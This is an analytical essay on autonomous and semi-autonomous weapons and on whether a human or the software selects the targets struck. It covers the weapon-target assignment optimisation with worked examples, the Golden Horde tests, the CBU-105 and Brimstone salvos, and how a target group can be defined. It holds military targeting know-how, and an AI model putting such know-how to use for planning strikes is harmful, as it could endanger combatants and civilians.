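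Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, took much longer to prepare. Ukrainian agents moved small drones deep into Russia in lorries, then used the drones to attack bombers parked at air bases. Ukraine's security service said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes to targets the service had designated. This is the attacker's account, and it doesn't specify whether each drone was meant to hit one particular aircraft, any aircraft in a row, or any bomber on the airfield.

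Parked aircraft don't move during an attack, which makes it much easier to carry out a choice that a planner made in advance. But they often stand close together. If bombers of one type are parked 60 metres apart and a drone's estimate of its own position may be wrong by 100 metres, the drone could hit a bomber next to the one it was aimed at. That strike would still be within the planners' choice if they had selected the whole row rather than a single bomber.

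A drone may also get its target from another drone. Heller (2023) reports that Ukraine's Punisher drones can attack without human intervention when they work with a smaller reconnaissance drone. This description doesn't establish whether a human selects the target. If an officer chose a fuel truck from the reconnaissance drone's pictures, she selected the target. If software in the reconnaissance drone found the truck and passed its position to the Punisher, no human selected the truck.

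### Gubrud's objection

Mark Gubrud, a physicist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, objects in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2015) that the semi-autonomous category includes missiles that search for targets after launch and "decide on their own that they have found them". He gives LRASM as a notorious example. In an e-mail quoted by Etopia News (2015), he complained of the "lack of any clear line" between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

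Gubrud's objection is partly about how a human nominates a target. She might do it by name, type, location, physical description, allegiance or behaviour. He asks whether the answers will become more permissive as the technology improves if the rules don't say which of these is enough. He also asks how a weapon will choose when it finds a group of targets but can attack only some of them.

In *Killer Robots In Plato's Cave*, a post on the website Slashdot, Lasrick quotes Gubrud's remark that if human nomination of the target is the only criterion, even the Terminator "might qualify as semi-autonomous". In the 1984 film, the machine is ordered to kill one particular woman, Sarah Connor. It looks her name up in a telephone directory and starts killing the women listed under it, beginning with the wrong ones. The order specifies a single person, but the machine works out for itself who that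 person is.

Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz defend treating homing munitions as semi-autonomous. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive (introduction to Scharre 2023, in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). In their view, the human has decided to attack a particular target, and the seeker only carries out that decision. They also warn against comparing new weapons with an idealised form of human control that existing weapons have never had. The United States made a similar distinction at the GGE in 2020. It listed as a separate kind of use autonomous functions that carry out an operator's intent to strike a specific target "more accurately and reliably".

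This defence has merit. If searching after launch were enough to make a weapon autonomous, a missile fired at a lone warship in an empty sea would be in the same category as a drone sent to patrol for any warship. People who worry about machines choosing whom to attack are usually worried about weapons like the drone.

The United States classes the anti-tank missile in its 2020 example as semi-autonomous when an operator fires it at a specific tank, and as autonomous when the operator sends it to loiter and find tanks. Gubrud would presumably accept the second classification. The dispute is about how to class the missile when the operator has a specific target in mind but the missile may find several objects that match it.

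One way to judge such a case is to ask what would have happened if the operator had chosen differently. In the warship example, the crew could have aimed at another ship 40 km away instead. If the missile gets a position update one minute before arrival, it will very probably hit whichever ship the crew picked. The crew's choice therefore determines the outcome, and Scharre and Horowitz are right that the seeker only carries out that choice.

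If the warship's position is ten minutes old and the water is crowded, the crew chooses only which patch of sea the missile searches. That patch contains nearly four ships on average, including the warship, and the software determines which one the missile hits. Gubrud is right about this shot. The crew fired because they had one ship in mind, but that intention does little to explain which ship the missile hit.

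No sharp boundary separates these cases. If the position report is five minutes old, the chance that the warship is alone is about half, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the crew selected what the missile hit. A rule could set a minimum for that chance or a maximum age for position reports. Either limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but crews could follow it and inspectors could check it.

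A stricter classification would not ban these missiles. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, stresses that United States policy does not require a human in the loop, contrary to what officials and commentators often say. If the Pentagon reclassified a ship-sorting missile as autonomous, it could still buy and use the missile after senior review. Putting a borderline missile in the autonomous category may therefore have only modest consequences under the directive, though it would matter more under a treaty that prohibited some autonomous weapons.

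Gubrud's worry about increasingly permissive answers is harder to dismiss. As seekers get better at telling ships apart, commanders will be tempted to fire with older information and into busier water, because the missile will still usually hit the right ship. The clause on the acquisition basket limits this if people take it seriously, since a better seeker doesn't remove the other ships from the basket. The general definition of a semi-autonomous weapon limits it much less.

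The Department of Defense has since answered one of Gubrud's questions. Under the definition in its 2023 directive, a target group cannot be specified by type alone. The directive has no comparable rule about physical descriptions. A crew could give a missile a detailed image of the one frigate they want to sink, but the image might match every frigate built to the same plans.

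## Machine assignment of weapons to an approved target list

Gubrud's question about how a weapon chooses among several targets applies even when a human has approved all of them, as with the six tanks and four missiles under instruction 2. If software assigns the missiles to tanks, it also determines which tanks are not attacked.

### The assignment problem

Engineers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. In its basic form, the software looks for the plan that minimises

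Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

with each weapon sent to at most one target. The symbols mean the following.

- Vⱼ is the value of target j, a number for how much the attacker wants to destroy it.
- pᵢⱼ is the kill probability, the chance that weapon i destroys target j if someone fires it at that target.
- xᵢⱼ is the decision. It is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 if it does not.
- Πᵢ multiplies across all the weapons, which gives the chance that target j survives everything sent at it. If two weapons with kill probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 attack the same target, it survives with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, assuming that one weapon's failure doesn't make the other's more likely.
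- Σⱼ adds up the results for all the targets. The total is the value the attacker should expect to be left standing.

A weapon not assigned to a target has x = 0 for that target. Any positive number to the power of zero is 1, so the weapon has no effect on the target's chance of survival. If x is 0 for every weapon, the target "is not attacked" (*Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2026), so the solution also determines which targets are spared.

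*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of each weapon to the total, so the software may hold a missile back if no remaining target is worth the expense.

Suppose a commander has approved three targets and has two weapons, A and B.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Kill probability of A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Kill probability of B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

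If she fires both weapons, there are nine possible plans. The next table gives the expected value destroyed under each, first with these numbers and then with target 3 worth 8 instead of 5. (Minimising the value left standing is the same as maximising the value destroyed.)

| Plan | Target 3 worth 5 | Target 3 worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A to 1, B to 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| A to 1, B to 2 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| A to 1, B to 3 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
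| A to 2, B to 1 | **13.2** | 13.2 |
| A to 2, B to 2 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| A to 2, B to 3 | 11.2 | **13.6** |
| A to 3, B to 1 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| A to 3, B to 2 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| A to 3, B to 3 | 4.6 | 7.4 |

With the original values, the best plan sends A to target 2 and B to target 1, and spares target 3. When target 3's value rises to 8, the best plan sends B there instead and spares target 1. The commander's list hasn't changed, but the software now attacks a different target. It spares target 1, the most valuable on the list, because a 60% chance of destroying a target worth 10 is slightly worse than an 80% chance of destroying one worth 8.

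The plan switches when target 3's value passes 7.5, so revising that value from 7.4 to 7.6 would change the plan. The kill probabilities matter just as much. With target 3 worth 8, raising B's estimated chance against target 1 from 0.60 to 0.65 would send B back to target 1. That estimate might come from a test range, and the commander might never see it.

### Static, dynamic and very large problems

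In the static version of the problem, the values and probabilities stay fixed and the software assigns every weapon at once. In the dynamic version, it revises the plan as targets move and results come in. One dynamic method is "shoot-look-shoot", in which a force fires some of its weapons, checks which targets survived and then assigns the rest.

The two versions can attack different targets. Suppose a force has two missiles, each with a 50% chance of destroying any target it attacks, and two targets worth 10 and 4. If it must commit both missiles at once, it should send both to the more valuable target, for an expected value of 7.5. If it can see the result of the first shot before firing again, it should fire one missile at the more valuable target, then send the second to the other target if the first succeeds and to the same target if it fails. This raises the expected value to 8.5,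 but nobody knows at the outset whether the less valuable target will be attacked.

The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of weapons and targets. With 80 of each, there are 80⁸⁰ ways to assign all the weapons, or about 10¹⁵². Mammadov and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case without computing time growing explosively as cases get larger. Engineers therefore often settle for a good plan they can find quickly.

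One common shortcut is to assign the weapons one at a time, always making whichever assignment destroys the most additional value. This finds the best plan in both versions of the example above, but not in every case. Suppose three targets are worth 10 each. Weapon A has kill probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 against targets 1, 2 and 3, and weapon B has 0.85, 0.1 and 0.3. The shortcut assigns A to target 1 and then B to target 3, which destroys an expected value of 12. The best plan assigns A to target 2 and B to target 1, which destroys 16.5. Target 3 is attacked under the shortcut but not under the best plan, so the programmer's choice of method also affects which targets are attacked.

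Exact methods have improved a great deal. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (2007) reported exact solutions for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) report a method that handles 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. They also found exact solutions in seconds to problems that had previously taken hours. Size alone is therefore a weaker reason to approximate now, at least when one computer has all the data.

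Weapons in flight may not have a central computer to rely on. The method that Mammadov and colleagues propose works without one. Each unit knows only about its own weapons and the targets it can observe. It calculates how much value one of its weapons would add to the current plan and sends that figure to its neighbours as a bid. The units then settle conflicting bids and repeat the process until they agree. The method keeps messages to a minimum because radio emissions can reveal a unit's position.

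### Who selected the target that was hit?

When software assigns weapons to targets on an approved list, there is a good case that a human selected those targets. The software cannot add to the list, so somebody has examined every target it might hit, and the commander has approved it. If a target listed as a tank turns out to be an ambulance, the mistake was in approving it. United States policy also supports this view, since it lets a semi-autonomous weapon prioritise targets that an operator has selected.

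Robert Work, a former United States Deputy Secretary of Defense, defends this sort of delegation in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He argues that once a human has started a sequence of actions meant to end in lethal force, the weapon may complete it without further oversight. He considers human judgment sufficient if the weapon's selection of a target is tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. This is an argument that the delegation is acceptable, but it doesn't show that the human selected the target, and Work himself describes the weapon as selecting it.

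The case that the machine selected the target starts from what selecting means. The software picks some candidates over others, which is selection in Sari's sense. He finds the same meaning in Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. When an attacker can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar advantage, the article requires the attacker to select the one expected to endanger civilians least. Every candidate in that situation is already a military objective, and the treaty still calls the choice between them selection. (The formula above has no term for danger to civilians, so the software will ignore this duty unless someone builds it in.)

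NATO's doctrine can support either view of whether ranking approved targets is part of selecting them. It defines joint targeting as "the process of selecting and prioritising targets", which suggests that prioritising differs from selecting. But Sari counts the ranking of approved targets as part of target selection, because a force with limited weapons may never reach the targets at the bottom.

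The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. Approving a tank permits the force to attack it, while assigning a missile to it commits the force to doing so. To select a target is to decide that it is to be attacked, so it matters what the commander meant by her list. If she wanted all six tanks destroyed but had too few missiles, she had decided that each was to be attacked, and the software only rationed the missiles. If she meant that any of the six would be acceptable and left the software to make the best use of four missiles, the software decided which tanks were to be attacked.

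If she would fire at the two remaining tanks given two more missiles, she had probably selected all six.

### Lists of six and lists of 6,000

Now suppose the commander has the same four missiles but a list of 6,000 approved targets. The software then chooses one of about 54 trillion possible sets of four targets, instead of one of fifteen.

If the enemy has 12,000 vehicles in the region and four will be hit, staff who approve a list of six have ruled out 11,994, and the software rules out two more. Staff who approve 6,000 have ruled out only half of the vehicles, and the software rules out another 5,996. It would be odd to give the staff full credit for selecting the four vehicles in the second case, even if they examined every file carefully. The commander might want all six vehicles on the shorter list destroyed, but she is unlikely to want all 6,000 destroyed, and a list that long usually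 contains the targets she would permit the software to choose.

Careful examination of each target is also unlikely. At ten minutes per target, reviewing 6,000 files takes 1,000 hours of work. At 20 seconds per target, it takes 33 hours, but 20 seconds is barely enough to look at a picture and read a label. Many of the vehicles will have moved before the review is finished.

Staff in a hurry may therefore approve targets in bulk. They might check a sample and approve the rest based on it. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the list contains 60 mistakes, but an officer who checks 100 entries at random has about a 36% chance of finding none. Staff might instead approve every entry that a computer scores above 0.9. The result is still a list of individual objects, but the officer has approved a rule for making the list and may not have considered any of the objects on it.

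The software may also make these mistakes more dangerous. It prioritises targets with both a high value and a high kill probability, so it tends to favour entries where an error has inflated either number. If someone types 80 instead of 8 for the value of a lorry, the lorry could go to the top of a list of 6,000, whereas the commander would probably notice the error on a list of six.

A fairly easy remedy is to have a human approve the plan as well as the list. Four missiles have at most four targets, however long the list is, so the commander could read the four files, check that each target is still where it should be, and reject any she doesn't want to attack. She would then have selected the targets, with the software providing what Sari calls decision support. This becomes harder with 400 missiles, and it works only if the missiles keep to the plan after launch.

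### Who sets the values

In the worked example, somebody raised target 3's value from 5 to 8. If the commander raised it because she considered destroying that target more urgent, the new plan reflects her choice, and it is reasonable to give her much of the credit for selecting target 3. The software computed the best way to act on her priorities.

But she might not have meant to spare target 1. She never lowered its value and still rates it above the other two. The result depends on how her values combine with the kill probabilities, so she could foresee it only by doing the calculation or seeing the plan. Even a commander who sets every value herself may therefore not know which targets she is choosing.

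With a long list, the commander is more likely to set values by type, such as 10 for a rocket launcher and 5 for a tank, and let software label the objects. If the software mistakes a tank for a launcher, it doubles the tank's value and may cause an attack that her priorities would not have led to.

Software could also estimate the targets' values directly, perhaps from what staff chose to attack in the past. A human would then have decided which targets are permissible but not which matter most, so this version gives the strongest grounds for saying that the machine selected the target.

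In the system that Mammadov and colleagues describe, every unit has an identification number and a value for each target. The paper treats the values as inputs and does not specify who sets them. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) proposes using a large language model to assign interceptors to incoming threats as a battle develops. A commander can read and correct a table of values, but checking why a language model prioritized one target over another is much harder.

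The Department of Defense requires weapons to use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. Assignment software could sensibly meet that requirement by recording the values and probabilities behind each plan and who or what supplied them, though the directive doesn't specifically require these records.

### Reassignment in flight

Armed forces have good reasons to let weapons change targets after launch. If the enemy shoots down one missile, another can take over its target, and missiles need not hit a tank that has already been destroyed. According to Work, weapons that coordinate their strikes this way should let planners fire fewer of them.

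With the original values of 10, 8 and 5, weapon A is on its way to target 2 and weapon B to target 1 when target 2 drives out of reach. The two best remaining plans each send one weapon to target 1 and the other to target 3, and each destroys an expected value of 9.0. The software, which assigned no weapon to target 3 at launch, now assigns one. The commander approved target 3, but if she looked at the plan before launch, she saw no weapon assigned to it.

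Her approval may also be out of date. Suppose target 3 is a rocket launcher on an empty farm track when she approves it, and 20 minutes later a line of refugees has stopped beside it. The launcher is still on the list, and the assignment formula cannot take the refugees into account unless a sensor detects them and someone has programmed the software to respond to them. This can also happen with a weapon that has a fixed target, but reassignment makes it more likely that the weapon will arrive somewhere nobody has checked recently.

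Staff may also approve a target with a particular weapon in mind. To limit harm to civilians, for instance, they may clear a launcher to be struck with a small warhead but not a large one. Software can follow this limit if programmers fix x at zero for every pairing of weapon and target that staff did not approve. If staff had cleared target 3 only for weapon A, the tie in the example would disappear and the software would send A to target 3 and B to target 1. Staff could also put an expiry time on each approval, or require the weapon to request approval before it switches targets.

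If the weapons detect a launcher that isn't on the list, they can ignore it or report it to an operator. If an operator then approves it and transmits its position, a human has selected the target after launch. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows this, because it requires an operator to have selected the target but doesn't say that this must happen before the weapon is fired. If the weapons add the launcher to the list themselves, they have selected a target that no human approved, however carefully staff compiled the rest of the list.

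### Golden Horde

The United States Air Force tested some of these functions in a programme called Golden Horde. Engineers fitted Small Diameter Bombs, which are guided glide bombs, with radios, processors and seekers that detect GPS jamming. The bombs could then share data in flight and coordinate their attacks.

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Golden Horde Colosseum*, a human operator selects the targets or target groups during mission planning. Planners also load rules of engagement into the weapons, which set out acceptable options and what to do if none is available. The weapons carry a "playbook" of group behaviours, or "plays", that they can switch on or off when certain conditions arise, much as an American football team may change its play after seeing how its opponents line up.

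In the first test, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two bombs. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021), the bombs began communicating with each other and their seekers detected a GPS jammer. Using rules that a planner had loaded, the bombs determined that the jammer was not the highest-priority target and identified the two that were. But the weapons' software had been loaded incorrectly, so the new guidance commands never reached the navigation system, and both bombs hit a "failsafe" location instead. Scott, in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*, called the result only a partial success.

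In the test, the weapons ranked targets and passed one over. Because of the fault, their selection had no effect on where they landed, so the test didn't show them hitting the targets they had selected.

The second test, in February 2021, used four bombs. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* reports that the bombs identified a "pop-up target", followed their rules of engagement, assigned themselves to several targets and struck them at coordinated times. The formula describes this kind of in-flight assignment, but the laboratory has not said whether the bombs used it.

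The laboratory's account also leaves out whether a planner had approved the pop-up target before launch. It might have been a known target that appeared late, in which case the bombs stayed within a human's list. If it only fitted the rules and the bombs attacked it, they selected the target themselves. Planners presumably knew what was on the test range, but a weapon used in war would not have that safeguard.

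In the last test, on 25 May 2021, two F-16s released six bombs. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) says a ground station sent the bombs a message in flight directing them to attack a new high-priority target. Two bombs also made a synchronised attack on a single location, while two others attacked separate targets. The message shows that people can change the target list after launch if the radio link works. The change would count as human selection if a person chose the new target, but a ground station could equally pass on a target that software had picked.

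The laboratory has given two different reasons for calling these weapons semi-autonomous. In its account of the first test, it said that they obey predefined rules and use only approved plays. In its later description of the programme, it said that they engage only targets or groups that a human operator has selected. Only the second reason matches the Department of Defense's definition. Obeying predefined rules does not make a weapon semi-autonomous, because an autonomous weapon, such as a missile sent to destroy any military vehicle in a given area, also obeys them.

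Aerospace Testing International, a trade publication, described the same bombs as "autonomously selecting a target after deployment". Both descriptions could be accurate if the bombs chose among targets a human had already approved. For the pop-up target, their accuracy depends on whether anyone had approved it.

### Programmes since Golden Horde

Golden Horde did not lead directly to a weapon in service. The laboratory said after the first test that it had no plans to put the technology into the Small Diameter Bomb, and it later cancelled tests with decoys and moved the work towards simulation. In Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Despite Golden Horde Success, USAF Not Ready to Make Technology Program*, General Arnold Bunch said the results were good but the technology would not yet become a formal acquisition programme. In November 2022, an Air Force official told the magazine that Golden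 Horde would close down and move into the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly with crewed fighters.

The Air Force is still interested in missiles that coordinate with each other. According to Air and Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Tests ‘Rusty Dagger’ Extended-Range Missile*, the Air Force's programme for cheap, mass-produced missiles, known as FAMM, began in the 2026 budget with a request for prototypes that included "networked datalinks" and "collaborative autonomy behaviors". That wording would cover both missiles that divide an approved target list among themselves and missiles that only coordinate their arrival times.

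The military has also tested armed drones in groups. DefenseScoop reported on a swarm demonstration at Camp Blanding in Florida on 8 January 2026, in which a drone blew up an inflatable tank. The explosion doesn't establish whether an operator or the swarm's software assigned that drone to the tank.

In July 2026, Air Force Materiel Command announced that a YFQ-44A, a new uncrewed aircraft, had fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target. The command stressed that humans keep oversight of weapon release. That oversight lets a person decide whether the aircraft fires. But if software has already assigned the missile to one of several aircraft on an approved target list, the person selects the target only if she can see which aircraft it is and choose another.

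## Human choice of a group and machine choice within it

When software chooses from an approved list, someone has approved each object it can attack. Under instruction 3, the commander approves a column of tanks as a whole, and the weapon chooses which tanks to hit. Armed forces have had weapons that work this way for decades, and the United States used one against an Iraqi column in 2003.

### Two-stage munitions

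In a two-stage munition, as CNAS describes it, a carrier flies to a group of targets that a human has selected and releases submunitions, smaller weapons with their own sensors. Each submunition then finds and attacks a vehicle without human help. The United States Army designed a version of its ATACMS missile to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles, but never fielded it.

The Air Force fielded the CBU-105, a bomb containing 10 submunitions. Each submunition holds four hockey-puck-shaped projectiles called skeets, so one bomb carries 40. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Devastating Impact of Sensor Fuzed Weapons* (1998) explains how a high-altitude attack works.

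1. The crew finds the group with the aircraft's sensors, or an outside sensor such as a radar aircraft supplies its location. The crew releases the bomb from above 15,000 feet, and a tail kit corrects its path for wind.

2. At about 1,500 feet, the bomb throws out its 10 submunitions, which come down on parachutes for about 20 seconds.

3. At about 100 feet, each submunition spins and throws out its four skeets.

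4. Each skeet searches the ground below with an infrared sensor for something hot, such as a tank's engine. Later versions also have a laser that helps to detect a vehicle's shape.

5. A skeet that finds a target fires a metal slug down into it. A skeet that finds nothing detonates at a preset time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBU-105 SFW*.

Humans have made their choice by the end of step 1, and the skeets select individual vehicles in step 4. A skeet has no information about the column. It looks for a hot vehicle nearby, so it attacks the column only because the crew delivered it there.

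The original version of the bomb covered about 500 by 1,200 feet, or 5.6 hectares. (CNAS gives 500 by 1,500 feet for the CBU-105.) If the tanks in a column are 50 metres apart, a 1,200-foot strip holds seven or eight of them. A column of twenty would be 950 metres long and would take three bombs, which carry 120 skeets in total.

In early April 2003, B-52 bombers dropped six CBU-105s on tanks heading south from Baghdad, the weapon's first use in combat. AFP's *US drops new hi-tech cluster bomb in Iraq* (2003) quotes US Central Command as saying the aim was "to stop an Iraqi tank column". The target was therefore the column, and it didn't much matter which tanks the skeets hit first. Burnham reports in an Air Force news story, *B-52 crews use 'smart-guided' cluster bomb*, that the attack destroyed the tanks. Neither account gives the number of tanks or lists what else the 240 skeets hit, so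 the attack is poor evidence of how well the skeets chose their targets.

Human Rights Watch counted 88 CBU-105s used in Iraq that year, carrying 3,520 skeets. The Air Force had run more than 111 tests of the weapon by 1998 but kept the kill probability secret. The Pentagon stopped buying cluster munitions in 2007. The manufacturer has since announced an end to production, but the weapons researcher Jenzen-Jones notes that other armed forces still have these and similar weapons.

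### Brimstone salvos

Brimstone, a British missile, does a similar job without a carrier. An aircraft fires several missiles at once, and each uses its own radar and software to recognise vehicles. Mulholland (2006) says in *The Royal Air Force’s New Precision Strike Weapon* that the crew must specify a target position, the distances at which the missile starts and stops searching, the distance at which it destroys itself, and an attack mode.

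In column mode, the crew fires three or six missiles, and each one engages the "nth target", where n depends on the number of weapons and their order of release. In area mode, up to 12 missiles search different patches of ground around the target position. In point mode, they all search the same patch.

When missiles select targets by counting along a column of vehicles, one added vehicle can change every target. Suppose three missiles are set to hit the second, fourth and sixth vehicles they recognise. If a lorry pulls in at the front and the software accepts it as a target, the missiles will instead hit the vehicles that were first, third and fifth.

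According to Mulholland, the missiles scored 21 hits from 22 shots in the Royal Air Force's trials. That total covers every attack mode and includes single shots, so it doesn't show how reliably missiles fired in a salvo divide up the targets in a column.

The first combat salvo came in Libya on 15 September 2011. The British government's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011) reports that NATO had located a large concentration of armoured vehicles. Two Tornado aircraft fired 24 missiles at them, according to Times Aerospace's *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success*. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, and the government thought the missiles had probably destroyed or badly damaged others. CSIS, a Washington research institute, lists no reported collateral damage, but its information comes from the British Ministry of Defence, whose forces carried out the attack.

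A trial in May 2013 shows the choice within a group more clearly. Al Defaiya's *MBDA’s Brimstone Missile Destroys Multiple Attack Craft* (2013) reports that the manufacturer, MBDA, launched three missiles in under a second at a simulated formation of five attack boats. All three hit boats, according to CSIS. The people running the trial chose the formation, but the missiles may have chosen which three of the five boats to hit, as the salvo mode allows. MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) still lists simultaneous fire-and-forget attacks as one of the missile's modes.

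The settings Mulholland lists include no description of a particular group. A crew could enter the same position and distances to attack a column they had just seen or to attack any armoured vehicle that might be on that stretch of road. The settings alone therefore don't show whether a human selected a group.

### What makes a group specific

The Department of Defense calls each of its example groups "particular", but Tan, in Just Security, points out that the department has not explained how tightly bound a group must be. "Particular" could mean that someone has observed the group, that its membership is fixed when the commander approves the attack, that the weapon can recognise its boundary, or that the group stays together until the attack.

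The most natural of these requirements is that the group has been observed. The observer need not be the pilot, since a CBU-105 can get its target location from an outside sensor without the pilot seeing the target. But suppose staff expect enemy reinforcements and order an attack on "the column that crosses the mill bridge tonight". This order is only a description, because no one has found a column yet and it fits whichever one turns up. A harder case is a battalion that nobody has seen but whose radio traffic places it in a certain wood. It seems reasonable to call that a particular group, because somebody has evidence of this battalion and its location.

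Some change in the group's membership must be acceptable. If the commander had to know every vehicle in the column, she would have a list of individual targets, and the directive's separate reference to groups would add very little. But an enemy field army is also a particular formation, and it might have 600 tanks spread across a province, with more arriving every day. If that counted as a specific target group, software could search the province for any of the army's tanks to attack, and the weapon would still be semi-autonomous. The word "particular" doesn't rule this out, but the directive also requires the group to be "discrete", which probably does if it means that the group stands apart from its surroundings.

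The weapon may be unable to recognise the group's boundary. With a CBU-105, the crew has to enforce it by opening the bomb in the right place. Five tanks spaced 50 metres apart make a column 200 metres long. If the bomb's strip of 366 by 152 metres is centred on the column and lined up with the road, it extends 83 metres past each end and 76 metres to either side of the road. A bus parked 60 metres from the road is not part of the column, but it is inside the strip, and a skeet might attack it if its engine is hot. The acquisition basket raises the same problem for a single ship. Brimstone's start-search and stop-search distances let a crew fit the search to the length of the column. A more capable weapon might also count the vehicles and call off the attack if there were too many.

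Finally, the group has to stay together. During a 20-second parachute descent, a column moving at 40 km/h travels about 220 metres, so the crew has to aim ahead of it, but it's still the same column. Over a longer interval it might split up, merge with another unit or drive into a town.

A row of parked bombers would meet all four criteria, because someone has seen it, the aircraft in it seldom change within an hour, its edges are easy to find, and it doesn't move. In Tan's account of Operation Spiderweb, Ukrainian operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision.

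A practical test is whether anyone could tell which vehicles present at the time of the attack belong to the group without relying on their type. Position is enough to identify the bombers, and seeing which vehicles are travelling together is usually enough to identify a column. An analyst with good intelligence might be able to identify the field army's vehicles, but a skeet or a Brimstone could not.

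### A formation that has scattered

Tan gives an example in which sorting becomes very difficult. A brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to look for cover. Tan doubts that the swarm should go on to search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. He says this would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice, even if the swarm stayed within its assigned search area. He also finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the attack would be responsible if the swarm then violated the law of armed conflict.

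At 40 km/h, a tank can travel 13 km in 20 minutes, so when the brigade launches the swarm, the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 560 km². The circle keeps growing while the drones are in the air, although tanks looking for cover may stop in the nearest wood. If the swarm had arrived five minutes after the sighting, the circle would have covered 35 km².

Whether a tank found there is still a selected target depends on what people know about it. If a drone has followed every tank since the formation broke up, the commander can identify each one, and all of them are still selected. If nobody followed them but there are no other tanks in the area, any tank the swarm finds must have come from the formation. Her choice still determines which tanks the swarm can hit, although she would need good evidence that no other tanks are in the area.

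Suppose the formation had ten tanks and there are 30 others of the same type in the area. If the swarm is equally likely to find any of them first, the chance that the first tank it finds came from the formation is one in four. The other 30 may be lawful targets, but she didn't select them. The swarm is now attacking any tank of a given type in a large area, as under instruction 4. The directive's definition of a group excludes a type of tank.

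The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the United States Navy has retired, raised a similar problem. Crews fired it at an enemy ship, and if it found nothing at the end of its flight, it searched the area the ship could have reached at full speed. CNAS classes it as an autonomous weapon, even though the crew had fired at a ship they believed to be there. By that standard, a swarm looking for scattered tanks is autonomous too. The standard seems too strict if no other tanks are in the area, but right if there are 30 others.

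Civilian traffic is a more serious problem. At two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, an area of 560 km² would contain about 1,100. If the swarm searched the whole area and its software misidentified one civilian vehicle in a hundred as a tank, it would make about 11 such errors, more than the number of real tanks in the formation. Over the 5.6 hectares that one CBU-105 covers, the same traffic density and error rate would produce one such error in about 900 attacks. Software that is accurate enough for attacking an intact column may therefore be far too inaccurate for finding its vehicles after they scatter.

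Vehicles can also join a column that has stayed together. If five more enemy tanks join, the commander's decision plausibly covers them, especially if her aim was to stop the column from reaching her troops. A civilian lorry is different, because she judged the column to be military and the lorry isn't. If fifteen cars full of fleeing families join twenty tanks, it is no longer clear that this is the group she approved.

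The directive's limits on the time and area of an engagement offer some protection. If the commander meant to strike a formation on one road, the swarm should stop or request her input once the tanks have left. But if her order allowed an hour's search over 560 km², the swarm could comply with the directive even though no one had selected the tanks it found.

The brigade could deal with this in advance, for example by ordering the swarm to attack only if at least seven of the ten tanks are within 500 metres of one another. Otherwise, the drones would send back pictures of the tanks they found so that an operator could choose among them, or return if jamming had cut the link. The numbers are arbitrary, but the rule would keep an attack on a formation from turning into a search for tanks.

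### Whether choosing the group is enough

CNAS explains that the Pentagon considers two-stage munitions semi-autonomous because a human selects the target or the specific group of targets. The argument is that the commander has judged the whole column to be a target and doesn't mind which tanks the skeets hit. If she had chosen a different column, the skeets would have attacked that one. An old-fashioned cluster bomb dropped on the same column would also hit some tanks and miss others, and nobody would deny that she selected the target.

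The comparison with an unguided bomb is only partly convincing. Chance largely determines where an unguided bomblet lands, but a skeet applies criteria to what it senses, which is close to what Sari means by selecting. CNAS itself describes each submunition as selecting a specific target in the group. A skeet also appears to select targets under the directive's definition, since it identifies an individual vehicle for engagement. The weapon is semi-autonomous only if it is enough for the operator to choose the group rather than the individual vehicle.

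The directive mostly supports that reading, because it lets the operator select "individual targets or specific target groups". But it also requires operator control over the decision to select "individual targets and specific target groups". A strict reading of the "and" could mean that the operator must choose the tank as well as the column. The drafters probably didn't intend this, because it would leave no room for choosing a group as a whole.

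The case against counting the choice of a group as human selection of the target starts from the fact that nobody has judged the individual vehicle. *Target profiles* (Moyes 2020), written for the campaign group Article 36, describes a process in which sensor data leads to force within an "envelope" of time and space, without human engagement. A skeet fits this description. The commander's view of the column determines where the skeet starts searching, but the skeet fires because of what its sensors detect.

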